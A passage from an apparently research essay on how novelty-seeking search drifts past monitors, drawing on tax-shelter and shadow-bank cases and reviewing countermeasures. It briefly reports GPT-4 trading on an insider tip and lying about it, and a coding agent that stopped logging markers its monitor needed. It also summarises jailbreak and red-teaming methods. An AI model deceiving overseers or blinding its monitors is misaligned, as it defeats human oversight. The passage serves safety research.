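Business can also move outside a regulatory boundary because someone has found a better way to do it. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, tried to separate this cause from the avoidance of regulation in US mortgage lending. *Shadow banks* here are lenders that do not take deposits and so are free from many banking rules. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and lenders that operated mainly online grew especially fast.

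Buchak and colleagues studied four changes that burdened banks more in some places than in others: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor. Traditional banks lent less where these changes constrained them more, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

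The researchers then built a mathematical model of the market to estimate how much each cause contributed. The working-paper version, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017), attributes about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. The split depends on the model's details. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reports up to 55% and 35%, from another draft.

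Banks withdrew, and lenders that were already outside the rules took some of their customers, so none of this growth required a lender to discover a gap. Similarly, in the odds calculation for removal, the uncovered share of violations rose without any strategy changing.

There was also a limit to how much business could move. Shadow banks have no deposits, so they have to sell most of their loans soon after making them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that shadow banks replaced traditional banks in making loans that are easy to sell, but could not do so where the lender has to keep the loan. Some activities covered by a rule may therefore have no close substitute outside it, and tightening the rule will then reduce the activity instead of moving it.

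### A simulated contest over tax

Tax shelters have gone through the same cycle. US authorities disallowed a widely sold shelter called BOSS and changed their audits to detect it, but the new audits missed a variant, Son of BOSS. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) used an evolutionary algorithm to simulate this cycle, so it is the closest link between legal gaps and the searches discussed earlier.

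Their program evolves two populations against each other. One contains tax schemes, each a sequence of transactions among taxpayers and partnerships. The other contains audit score sheets, which divide a fixed total of one point among several kinds of suspicious event. A scheme's audit score s, which stands for its chance of an audit, is the sum of the points for the events it contains. If the scheme shelters an amount d from tax, its fitness is

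d × (1 − s),

and the score sheet's fitness is the same number with a minus sign. Suppose two schemes each shelter $79. One contains an event worth 0.5 points, so its fitness is 39.5. The other contains no event on the sheet and has a fitness of 79. Selection therefore prefers an uncovered scheme to a covered one that saves the same tax, though neither gets credit for being new.

The researchers tested the program on a known scheme called iBOB. In the example, a Mr. Jones owns, through partnerships, a $198 share of a hotel. The share cost $119 for tax purposes, so selling it would bring a taxable gain of $79. To avoid this, a trust that Jones controls buys the share from his partnership for a $198 promissory note that is never meant to be paid. No tax is due on the note until the trust pays it. A tax election then lets the trust count $198 as its cost, so no taxable gain remains when the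 hotel is sold to an outside buyer.

Hemberg and colleagues ran three main experiments, each with 100 runs of 100 generations and 100 members in each population. The experiments differed in what the auditors could detect.

| What the score sheets could detect | What happened |
|---|---|
| Three other kinds of suspicious transaction, but not iBOB | The search found iBOB in 34% of runs, and it then took over |
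| Every kind of transaction that could shelter a large gain, including iBOB | Audits kept the schemes' fitness at its minimum |
| All of these, but with the lowest-scoring kind always set to zero | Schemes and audits took turns gaining the advantage |

The first experiment shows the effect of removal most clearly. In runs that found iBOB, the population initially moved toward schemes that the auditors could detect. iBOB took over only after the score sheets had adapted and made those schemes unprofitable. In the other runs, the two populations settled into a stalemate or kept alternating. An undetectable scheme was always available, but most runs did not find it within 100 generations.

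The second experiment agrees with the earlier calculation that removal causes no drift when a monitor has no weak spots. The third supports Kane's dialectic less than it seems to, because the researchers added the zero to produce lasting oscillations. They justify it as a way to represent limited auditing resources. New schemes also spread quickly while audits took longer to catch up, even though both populations were the same size, and the researchers built this result in less directly.

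In another test, Hemberg and colleagues added more layers of partnerships between Jones and the hotel. The search found a version of iBOB that worked with the extra layers. It never found a similar version in which the trust bought a share further up the chain, which would have saved no tax. A novelty search might have kept this variant because it involved a different purchase, but their search favored schemes that saved tax.

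They describe their model of transactions, audits and tax law as very simplified. They wrote the list of possible transactions themselves, and it included everything needed for iBOB. The experiments therefore show that selection can assemble a known scheme from supplied parts, which is easier than finding an unnoticed gap in the full tax code. A related MIT thesis, Bhattacharya's *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, also focuses on iBOB.

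### Whether AI widens the difference in speed

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to help firms more than it helps regulators. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they argue that well-funded firms optimize to get around rules rather than simply complying with them. Supervisors can inspect only a small part of a very complex system, and the results of avoidance may become visible only after a crisis has begun.

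Their 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, applies this argument to capital rules. They write that AI is very good at searching for arrangements with the same economic result but a lower capital charge, and that it can find and exploit gaps faster than human supervisors can respond. Supervisors' warning systems rely on past practice, so they may miss new risks. Fines and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm, although they still matter to the bank that uses it.

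Giving supervisors their own AI system could create another weakness. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that such a system needs precise, fixed objectives, which make it more predictable than a human regulator, who can be deliberately vague. Firms could then work out what the system will miss.

The argument is plausible but mainly a forecast. In the experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, researchers told GPT-4, a language model from 2023, that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal stock tip. The model traded on the tip and lied about it. In Kane's terms this is evasion, because the model broke a rule it had been given instead of looking for a lawful way around it. Better evidence would come from measuring how long firms take to design a product around a new rule, and comparing firms that use AI heavily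 with similar firms that do not.

Finding gaps faster also matters only if firms or regulators have trouble finding them. Supervisors already knew about the conduits in 2004, so an AI system that pointed them out would have added little. Authorities that want to close gaps could run the search first. The tax program works without taxpayers' records, and an agency could use it to look for schemes that a planned change in audits would encourage.

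### What carries over to novelty-seeking search

The financial cases are mostly evidence about removal and incentives. Banks and tax advisers can read the rules, hire lawyers to interpret them, and estimate how much money a gap is worth, while a novelty score contains none of this information.

Success in these cases also didn't require much novelty. By January 2007 there were 301 conduits with 127 sponsors, and most of their commercial paper carried the same kind of guarantee. Banks kept copying the design because it made money. A novelty score would have been high for the first few conduits and low for the next 290. A search that rewarded only novelty would have left the design for others, perhaps ones that capital rules covered adequately.

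The conduits also stayed close to ordinary lending. A liquidity guarantee differed from a credit guarantee by a clause about default, and the two had nearly the same effect. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, and an obvious response is to regulate transactions by their substance instead of their form. None of these cases is a good example of a strategy far from anything a monitor's designers have seen.

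Firms can lobby regulators to write an exemption or keep an existing one, and so influence what is monitored. A search with a fixed monitor has no equivalent. The coding agent that stopped recording the markers its monitor needed is a closer case, but it changed the evidence available to the monitor rather than influencing the people who make the rules.

Not all financial innovation is avoidance. In 1991 Kane named technology, not regulatory change, as the main force reshaping financial firms. In 2012, while attacking shadow banking, he granted that nearly all forms of it bring society some benefit. Buchak and colleagues found that online mortgage lenders seemed to offer a better product, for which customers paid 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest. A regulator who blocked every product that existing rules did not cover would have stopped these lenders as well as the conduits.

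## Countermeasures that restrict the search

AI developers who try to keep a search within monitored territory also risk blocking useful results. But they have more control than regulators do, because they decide which candidates the search keeps, what it rewards and which actions it allows.

### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley also proposed *minimal criteria novelty search*, a restricted version of novelty search. A candidate must pass a fixed test before it can reproduce, and those that pass are selected by novelty. In the earlier maze example, a rule that robots must finish within 2 units of the exit would let robot B reproduce but not robot A, even though A had the higher novelty score.

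*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) reports that this method solved two maze tasks more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search for reward. A test can also limit an unbounded space. For example, when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the original walls, the search got lost in open ground. A rule that robots must finish inside the original walls would have prevented this.

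The method has several drawbacks. Someone has to know the task well enough to write the test, and a badly chosen test can rule out whole types of solution. If the test is too strict, most altered copies of a good candidate fail it, which wastes evaluations. If no candidate passes at the start, the search is effectively random, so developers may have to supply one that already passes. Gomes and colleagues avoid some of these problems by starting with a lenient test and making it stricter as the search proceeds.

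As a safety measure, a minimal criterion excludes only the violations its test detects. Developers would probably write the test from failures they had already seen, so it would have the same gaps as a monitor built that way. The criterion removes detected strategies in every generation while novelty search supplies new ones, which quickly raises the share of violations that the test doesn't cover. A limit that applies everywhere, such as never touching a wall, avoids much of this problem because developers don't have to list the ways of breaking it.

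Keeping the test but dropping the novelty score may not reduce drift, because a search can spread out without a novelty score. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolved mazes together with the agents that navigate them, using a minimal criterion and no behaviour descriptor or archive. A single run still produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes.

### Capped bonuses

Instead of rejecting candidates, developers can limit how much novelty is worth. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with a bonus for responses that the model itself found surprising. The surprise B is the average of −log p over the words or word pieces in a response, where p is the probability the model gave to each. With r as the reward for the answer, the total reward is

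r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB).

The bonus is at most |r|/κ before it is weighted by ω, which changes during training. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. The table shows the total reward for three invented levels of surprise, with ω set to 1.

| Surprise B | Correct, r = 1 | Wrong, r = −1 | Wrong, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |

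A wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, no matter how surprising the wrong answer is. The cap takes effect when B reaches 1/3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 72% per word piece. Beyond that point, making a response stranger earns no extra reward.

The last column shows a weakness of the rule. If wrong answers earn 0, the cap is also 0 and there is no bonus. Every response to a problem that the model always gets wrong then earns the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce on the problems where the model most needs to try something new.

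The paper's proof assumes that wrong answers earn −1, which keeps the bonus in effect. But when every response is wrong, the rewards differ only by the bonus, so training pushes the model toward the more surprising wrong answers.

The cap also restrains novelty less than it seems to. As in Tava's red-teaming runs, training weights each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, and the four familiar ones receive 1.10 while the four surprising ones receive 1.30. The average is 1.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the familiar responses get a weight of −1 and the surprising ones +1. The weights would be the same if the familiar responses had been wrong and received 0. In a group like this, the cap limits the size of the bonus but not how strongly training favours novelty. A capped bonus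 could therefore still have favoured the padding in the coin problem.

Reducing the weight ω over time limits how long the pressure lasts. The model averaged 48.2% on four mathematics benchmarks both without a bonus and with a constant one. Reducing the bonus gradually gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and keeping it high at first and then removing it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%. So a temporary bonus can also improve performance, though removing it does not undo what the model has already learned.

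### DIVER's safeguards

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* introduces DIVER, a method that caps its diversity reward and grants it only for correct answers. One version rewards a response for being worded differently from other responses to the same problem. Another rewards it for the share of its formulas that appear in no other response. DIVER limits the diversity score to 0.65 and multiplies it by at most 0.1, so a correct answer worth 1 can earn up to 0.065 extra. The multiplier falls during training.

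The researchers tested the restriction to correct answers by varying which responses could earn the bonus. When all responses or only wrong ones could earn it, test performance fell sharply and responses became extremely long, because length made it easier to be different. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Only the version that limited the bonus to correct responses avoided both problems.

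The paper also includes a proof that the diversity reward leaves the best possible policy unchanged. This property did not protect the versions without the safeguard, because a model can learn to exploit an easy reward long before it reaches that policy.

DIVER gives no bonus on problems where every attempt fails, so it has the same weakness as the capped bonus when the reward is 0. This seems to have done little harm. DIVER left fewer training problems entirely unsolved than the other exploration methods tested, perhaps because habits learned on easier problems helped with harder ones. It averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for similar training without the diversity reward.

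DIVER's safeguards would not catch irrelevant formulas added after a correct answer, which would probably raise both diversity measures.

### Staying near a reference model

Developers can also charge a model for moving away from an earlier version they trust. They usually measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, so the charge is called a *KL penalty*. Write π(o) for the probability that the trained model gives response o, and π₀(o) for the probability under the trusted reference model. Training then maximizes the expected value of

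r(o) − β · log(π(o)/π₀(o)),

where responses come from the trained model. A response that has become ten times as likely as before incurs a charge of 2.3β. The expected value of the logarithm is the KL divergence.

If training found the best policy under this rule, each response's probability would be proportional to π₀(o) · e^(r(o)/β). A rare response can therefore become common if its reward is high enough relative to β. Suppose the reference model makes a useful discovery once in 1,000 attempts and exploits a harmful loophole equally often. Both get a reward of 1 because the reward function does not distinguish between them, and every other response gets 0.

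| Penalty strength β | Useful discovery | Harmful loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% |

No value of β, the weight on the KL penalty, separates the discovery from the loophole, because the penalty depends only on how unlikely a response was under the reference model. It would help if the reference model already favoured the discovery. If it made the discovery ten times as often as it used the loophole, that ratio would remain after training, as long as both earned the same reward.

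The best argument for the penalty is that it tends to keep the model where monitors work, if developers built those monitors around the reference model's behaviour. It directly opposes a novelty reward that increases with distance from a frozen copy. But a model can stay close to the reference model in probability and still behave in ways the monitors don't cover, and it incurs no penalty for keeping a loophole that the reference model already uses.

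The CDE and DIVER papers include the penalty in their formulas but set its weight to zero in their experiments. Neither tests what harm the penalty would have done, so they show only that some researchers who want exploration leave it out. In automated red teaming, a stronger penalty made test cases more varied but less effective, so the penalty does not always reduce variety.

### Human-like interest

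The restrictions described so far depend on a fixed test, a reward or an older model. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to judge what is worth exploring. Its aim is to stop agents from wasting time on tasks that are new and learnable but pointless, such as endlessly rearranging silverware.

The system first gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. A language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent can already do and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 10 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones started with equal weights, the boring ones would fall from 90% of the agent's practice to about 0.9%.

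Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple game about gathering materials and making tools. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
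| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

The restriction helped the agent learn more tasks of both kinds. The judge did almost as well as one that always gave the right label. But the researchers had defined in advance which tasks were boring, and real disagreements about what is worth pursuing are harder to settle.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model is asked to propose an interesting new task for a simulated robot and write the code for the robot's surroundings and reward. A second judge compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. Removing both the request for interesting tasks and the second judge made the tasks less diverse, though the researchers ran each version only three times, without training the robots. A judge can therefore widen a search by discarding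 near copies.

If the judge wrongly labels a useful task boring, the search may effectively lose it. In the example with 100 tasks, a task with the reduced weight would come up about once in 10,000 samples. OMNI-EPIC discards such a task, though the generator could propose it again.

The opposite mistake is more worrying for safety, because an interesting strategy may be unsafe, such as a new way to break into a computer. A judge trained on human writing may also be least reliable on behaviour that nobody has written about, where other monitors are weak too. Such a judge might still reduce drift by steering the search toward things people recognize, but neither study tested this.

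Zhang and colleagues expect that if developers trained a task generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting, its ratings might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. They suggest updating the judge with human ratings. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* goes further by having people guide the search themselves, which limits it to as many candidates as they can look at.

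OMNI-EPIC also depends on a program that checks whether the robot has completed each task. Faldor and colleagues compared the program's results with the judgments of 50 people and found 72.7% agreement. They note that the check is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because the robot does not train on it. But training on a new task starts from a robot that passed an earlier one, so a robot that passes by mistake can still influence later robots.

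### Allow-lists and sandboxes

An *allow-list* permits certain actions and blocks everything else, including actions that nobody thought of. In the story of the nearest unblocked strategy, by contrast, the programmers had to forbid each bad plan separately.

A short list of actions can still produce a huge range of behaviour. In another of the OMNI experiments, the agent worked in a simulated kitchen with 13 permitted actions, including picking up, putting, slicing and switching on, which can be combined into about 138 billion sequences of ten actions. As part of a comparison, GPT-4 translated randomly generated tasks from code into English, and it changed an instruction to put a knife in a pot into one to put a knife in the microwave. The list of permitted actions would not stop an agent from doing that and then switching the microwave on.

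Allow-lists limit which actions an agent can take, but harm depends on the effects of those actions. The coding agent that stopped recording the markers its monitor needed did so by editing its own code, which it was allowed to do. A developer could instead use an outcome-based monitor, which checks effects.

A *sandbox* is an environment that keeps whatever an agent does inside it from affecting anything outside. In a simulator, for example, a robot can fall over thousands of times without damaging anything. But the simulator isolates only the robot. The program that creates the simulation runs on a real computer, so if a language model writes that program, developers also need to restrict the program's access to files and networks.

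Isolation also limits what a search can find. Faldor and colleagues confined OMNI-EPIC to one physics simulator and acknowledge that this restricts the tasks it can create. They suggest removing the limit by letting the system write any code, including code that downloads, installs or modifies other simulators. The search could then cover a wider range of tasks, but developers would have much more to isolate.

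### What restriction costs

The main objection to all these methods is that useful discoveries often depend on odd intermediate steps. A restriction can mislead a search in the same way that Lehman and Stanley say an objective can. A test that rejected every new version worse than its parent would have eliminated two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

A restriction is more likely to block a result that takes more steps to reach. Suppose it blocks one step in ten, regardless of where the step leads. The search would still reach a discovery ten steps away 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time, and a loophole two steps away 81% of the time. It would find fewer of both, but more than twice as many loopholes per discovery as it would without the restriction. Fewer discoveries would be lost if several routes led to each one, and the restriction would block more loopholes than discoveries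 if the loopholes were farther away.

*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) measured the trade-off for a program that designs houses in a game. With no minimum score, novelty search found about 181 novel houses on average. A minimum of 0.1 reduced that by about two thirds, to about 62, and doubling the minimum to 0.2 made almost no further difference.

Many of the lost designs were probably poor. Without a minimum, the houses in the population scored only 0.033 on average, so at most a third of them could have reached 0.1, assuming scores cannot be negative. The best house was about equally good in all three versions.

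The loss was smaller in the simulated chase, where requiring above-median success slightly narrowed the predators' overall spread but widened their spread over high-scoring regions. Together with the results for DIVER and OMNI, this suggests that a restriction can improve a search when most of what it excludes is useless. But none of these experiments counted harmful strategies that a monitor missed, so they measure restriction's effect on discovery but not on safety.

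How much a restriction helps depends on what it excludes. In the example with 1,000 cells, suppose an allow-list removes 600 of the 700 uncovered cells and 50 of the 300 covered ones. A uniform search would then put 29% of its effort into uncovered cells instead of 70%. If useful discoveries were spread evenly over the cells, the list would also remove 65% of those discoveries.

Developers can avoid some of this loss by letting the search take odd steps inside a sandbox and testing only what they intend to use outside it. If the restriction that blocks one step in ten were replaced by a single test at the exit with the same error rate, 90% of discoveries would get through, up from 35%. But 90% of loopholes would also get through, up from 81%, so the exit test would have to be much better at recognizing loopholes. The trials must also do no harm, which developers can arrange more easily for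 a simulated robot than for an agent that deals with real people.

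## Countermeasures that extend monitoring as the search moves

Developers can extend their monitoring to follow a search instead of restricting the search. They can use its archive and novelty scores to decide what to review.

### Reviewing the most novel strategies first

Developers could rank each batch of new strategies by novelty and have reviewers label the top ones as allowed or forbidden. They would then retrain the monitor on these labels before the next batch.

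Suppose a batch contains 100 strategies, reviewers have time for 10, and every uncovered strategy ranks above every covered one.

| Uncovered strategies in the batch | Found by random review, on average | Found by ranked review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 70 | 7 | 10 |

Ranking finds ten times as many uncovered strategies in the first case but only about 1.4 times as many in the second, so it helps most while uncovered strategies are rare. Once they make up most of the batch, 60 of them go unreviewed however good the ranking is. To review them all, developers would need seven times as much review capacity or a search slowed to about 14 strategies per batch. Retraining could also close the gap, but only if each label extended the monitor's coverage to about seven strategies.

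A real ranking would be worse, partly because the archive may be full of strategies that nobody has reviewed. After a search has produced 1,000 variants of a loophole, the next variant gets a low novelty score even if the monitor has no labelled example of the loophole. Measuring novelty as distance from the labelled cases would avoid this problem.

Auditors use a similar loop to look for suspicious entries in a company's accounts. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in a real ledger of about 280,000 entries. Of the 100 entries that each of three detectors ranked highest, about 98 were anomalies, but at least 95 of these were of one type, entries in an account that the company had never used before. A fourth detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several types.

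Feeding reviewers' labels back to a detector mostly helped it find more anomalies of the types it had already found. On a public ledger with eight types of anomaly, feedback raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Developers could reserve some reviews for each region of behaviour space and randomly choose a few strategies to review, so that reviewers have a chance to see types ranked near the bottom.

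The most unusual examples may also be poor training material. In *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, Sasli and Coughlin (2026) hid one class of data from a classifier, then added some of its members back as labelled examples. In one test, the classes were 22 kinds of glitch in gravitational-wave detectors. With 20 labelled examples, the classifier recognized 82% of the hidden class's other members when the researchers chose the examples at random, but only 66% when they chose the most anomalous ones. The classifier seems to learn to recognize the most anomalous members from very few examples, so labelling more of them adds little.

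That comparison favours random choice, because real reviewers do not know in advance which items belong to the new class. Sasli and Coughlin therefore also mixed the hidden glitches with known ones and a second hidden class. In 20 reviews, choosing the most anomalous items found 15.6 members of the new class on average, compared with 12.9 when choosing at random from everything the detector flagged. The classifier still learned less from the most anomalous items, recognizing 57% of the other members, compared with 66% after random choice.

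It did slightly better, at 68%, when the researchers used the anomaly ranking only to find the first two members of the new class, then retrained the classifier and sampled from the examples it flagged as belonging to that class. A similar change helped with photographs but not with heart recordings. For monitoring, this suggests using novelty to discover a new kind of violation and then labelling a broader sample of it.

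The number of labels needed also depends on how similar the new class is to the known ones. When Sasli and Coughlin replaced the three most similar known classes with three very different ones, the median number of labels needed to recognize 80% of the new class's members fell from 4.3 to 1.6. A violation that closely resembles permitted behaviour will therefore probably take more review than a distinctive one.

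### Testing scenarios before the search reaches them

Ranked review can begin only after the search has produced something new. In *coverage-driven testing*, engineers try to anticipate the situations an autonomous vehicle could meet by listing them, recording which ones they have tested, and generating the missing ones. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how this method developed as an alternative to testing by distance driven, which is impractical for highly automated vehicles. Engineers could drive a car a million kilometres on quiet motorways and learn little about how it handles a child running into the road.

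*SCOUT* (2025) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the degree to which a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible where the system is meant to operate. Engineers could test every situation on their list and still have a monitor that misses most violations, so they need to measure both this coverage and the share of violations the monitor catches.

*Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a program that lists the possible combinations of chosen conditions and another that turns each combination into one or more simulations. A monitor then checks whether each simulation produced the intended situation, and the simulation counts toward coverage only if it did. For example, if a pedestrian is supposed to cross in front of the car but stays on the pavement, that situation remains untested.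 *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that engineers can also use coverage measures to decide when to stop testing.

In 2026 a post on the technology blog of Foretellix, a maker of testing software for autonomous vehicles, proposed using the method in alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Developers would describe situations by features such as the model's role, its incentive to misbehave and how serious the consequences are. They would write training stories for each combination of features, test the model, train it further where it failed, and test it again after later stages of training.

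Six features with five values each give 15,625 combinations, too many to test. The post suggests starting with pairs of features and choosing the values of the other features at random, which leaves 375 pairs of values to cover.

One invented example in the post is an AI chief executive tempted by profit. Developers have run 23% of the planned tests for this combination of role and temptation, and the model failed 0.5% of the completed tests. If 1,000 tests were planned, that would be about one failure in 230, and the true failure rate could easily be 2%. Developers who saw only the model's average score might overlook that the low rate is weak evidence of safety.

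If the simulated executive fixes prices with a competitor, the developers would run many variations of that simulation to learn how far the problem extends. They would then write training stories for the whole area instead of correcting only that failure. The patch could cover more than the nearest unblocked strategy.

The proposal rests on an analogy and reports no experiment on a language model. The features that matter to a car, such as weather and road type, are fairly easy to list, but an AI that runs companies could adopt kinds of business strategy that nobody has listed. The post calls this growth in the number of features perhaps the hardest problem. Searching for novelty makes this problem worse because it may produce behaviour that differs in a feature missing from the list. An archive would help developers notice such behaviour if they checked for strategies that fit none of their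 categories.

According to the post, the method is also less useful for security than for safety, because failure rates mean little when an adversary can exploit the worst case every time. A search that rewards novelty alone is closer to the safety case, because it doesn't select for failures. Removing the strategies that the tests detect brings it closer to the security case, so a low average failure rate is much less reassuring.

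### Training against varied attackers

Developers can also prepare a model, the *defender*, for another search by training an attacker to find its weaknesses and training the defender to resist. KataGo's defences worked poorly against newly trained attackers, perhaps because the training attacks were too similar. Language models face the same problem. Late in Tava's runs, one common opening accounted for 83–88% of the attacker's test cases when the defender was also learning, and for 80–92% when it was frozen.

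The attackers must be strong as well as varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when they trained both models from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an attacker for spreading its attacks over a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. The diversity reward is how much an attack increases the evenness of that spread, divided by the largest increase possible at that point. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full reward of 1, or half that if it fails. The defender trained on new attacks and on old ones that still seemed dangerous, so that it would not forget how to resist them.

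The table shows the success rate, in percent, of unseen attack methods against one small language model. It includes two earlier methods that train an attacker and defender together, MAGIC and the self-play method from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

| Unseen attack | No such training | Self-play | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
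| GCG, which searches for text to add to a prompt | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| TAP, which explores a tree of rewritten prompts | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

DACE did best in every row, but its lead over MAGIC was small in the first two. The last row matters most for a moving search, because the grid described only single prompts and the defender had not trained on conversations. The attack still succeeded on 79.1% of harmful requests, where success means that at least one of ten strategies worked.

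It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from variety, since DACE added both the diversity reward and the replay of old attacks. Near the end of training, DACE's attacker reached 88% of the grid's cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, but their attacks were spread about equally unevenly (entropies of 3.46 and 3.38 out of a possible 4.79), so many of the extra cells probably contained few attacks. The reward also relied on the attacker's own label for each attack's cell, so the attacker could have earned some credit by mislabelling.

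Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the source of the attacks. They trained one defender on attacks from a model that had learned by trial and error, without examples of known methods, and another on attacks from a single existing method, PAIR. Against five attack methods, a score for harmful responses fell by 43.2% for the first defender and by 28.6% for the second, even though the second had been trained on PAIR. The result supports using a broader source of attacks, but not necessarily a novelty reward, because the trial-and-error attacker had none.

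The first defender improved least on the attacks that differed most from its training. The harm score fell by only 20–28% for PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal. When attackers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, the score on one of two test sets rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The largest gains may also overstate how well the defender handles new attacks. Its training attacks often used fiction and role play, which are already common in jailbreaks, so a new method may have resembled attacks it had trained on.

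This defender's robustness came with false alarms. In one test, it answered all 100 ordinary requests but only 44.4% of 250 safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, and 8% of those set in games or stories. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50. DACE mostly avoided this tradeoff. Its defender answered 94% of the same kind of safe request, the same share as before training.

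Older kinds of model benefit similarly from training on varied attacks. In *destroR* (2025), Bangla text classifiers trained on every family of attack together were more robust than those trained on any one family. But the combined training included the attacks used in the test, so this is only weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. Training on one family also reduced the success of attacks from others, which is better evidence of a partial benefit.

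### Keeping a monitor out of selection

None of these methods shows whether the search has learned to avoid the monitor that developers are improving. To check, developers can keep a second monitor whose verdicts never affect which strategies survive. If the first monitor detects fewer violations over time but the second does not, the search has probably learned to avoid detection by the first.

Yu and colleagues used a simple form of this, with the classifier Qwen3Guard supplying the rewards during training and a different model, GPT-4o, judging the unseen attacks. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares safety classifiers, drew a test set of 42,899 examples from outside sources and used it only after choosing its models.

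The second monitor must have different blind spots, so it should not learn from the same examples as the first. Fomin's results for malicious prompts support holding out whole datasets for this purpose.

A safeguard's measured strength also depends on the attacks used to test it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that one safeguard let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search but about 19% by an attacker based on a language model. The language-model attacker typically tried 24 candidates for each harmful behaviour, while the genetic search tried 720. Developers who tested only with the genetic search would have thought the safeguard much stronger than it was.

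A held-out monitor protects less the more often developers use its results to choose which version of a model to keep. Suppose every version has the same fault, and the monitor misses it in a random 10% of versions. If the developers discard each version that fails and train another, the chance that at least one passes rises from 10% with one version to 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. This happens even if nobody trains against the monitor.

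The same thing can happen through design decisions. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), engineers reviewed a detector's mistakes on images from 15 categories and added the corrections to its memory. In a held-out test, the corrections had no benefit or did harm in six categories, because many of them repeated what was already in the memory. The researchers then accepted only corrections that differed enough from the memory's contents, which removed the harm in five of the six.

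The held-out test was valuable here because the loop might otherwise have kept making the detector worse. But once its results had inspired the new rule, success in the same categories became weaker evidence that the rule would work elsewhere. Developers can slow this loss of evidential value by consulting the held-out monitor rarely, recording every use, and keeping another in reserve for the final decision. They also have to replace monitors as they use them up, which becomes expensive if each one needs its own source of labelled violations.

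### Judging substance instead of form

Outcome-based monitors need less updating because they check what a strategy did, however unfamiliar it was. The counterpart in finance and tax is a rule based on a transaction's substance instead of its form.

The accounting rule that threatened banks' conduits in 2003 was of this kind. It tested whether any one party had most of a structure's expected gains or losses, as GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* explains. The rule had some effect. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of conduits' commercial paper began to decline when the rule was proposed, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it.

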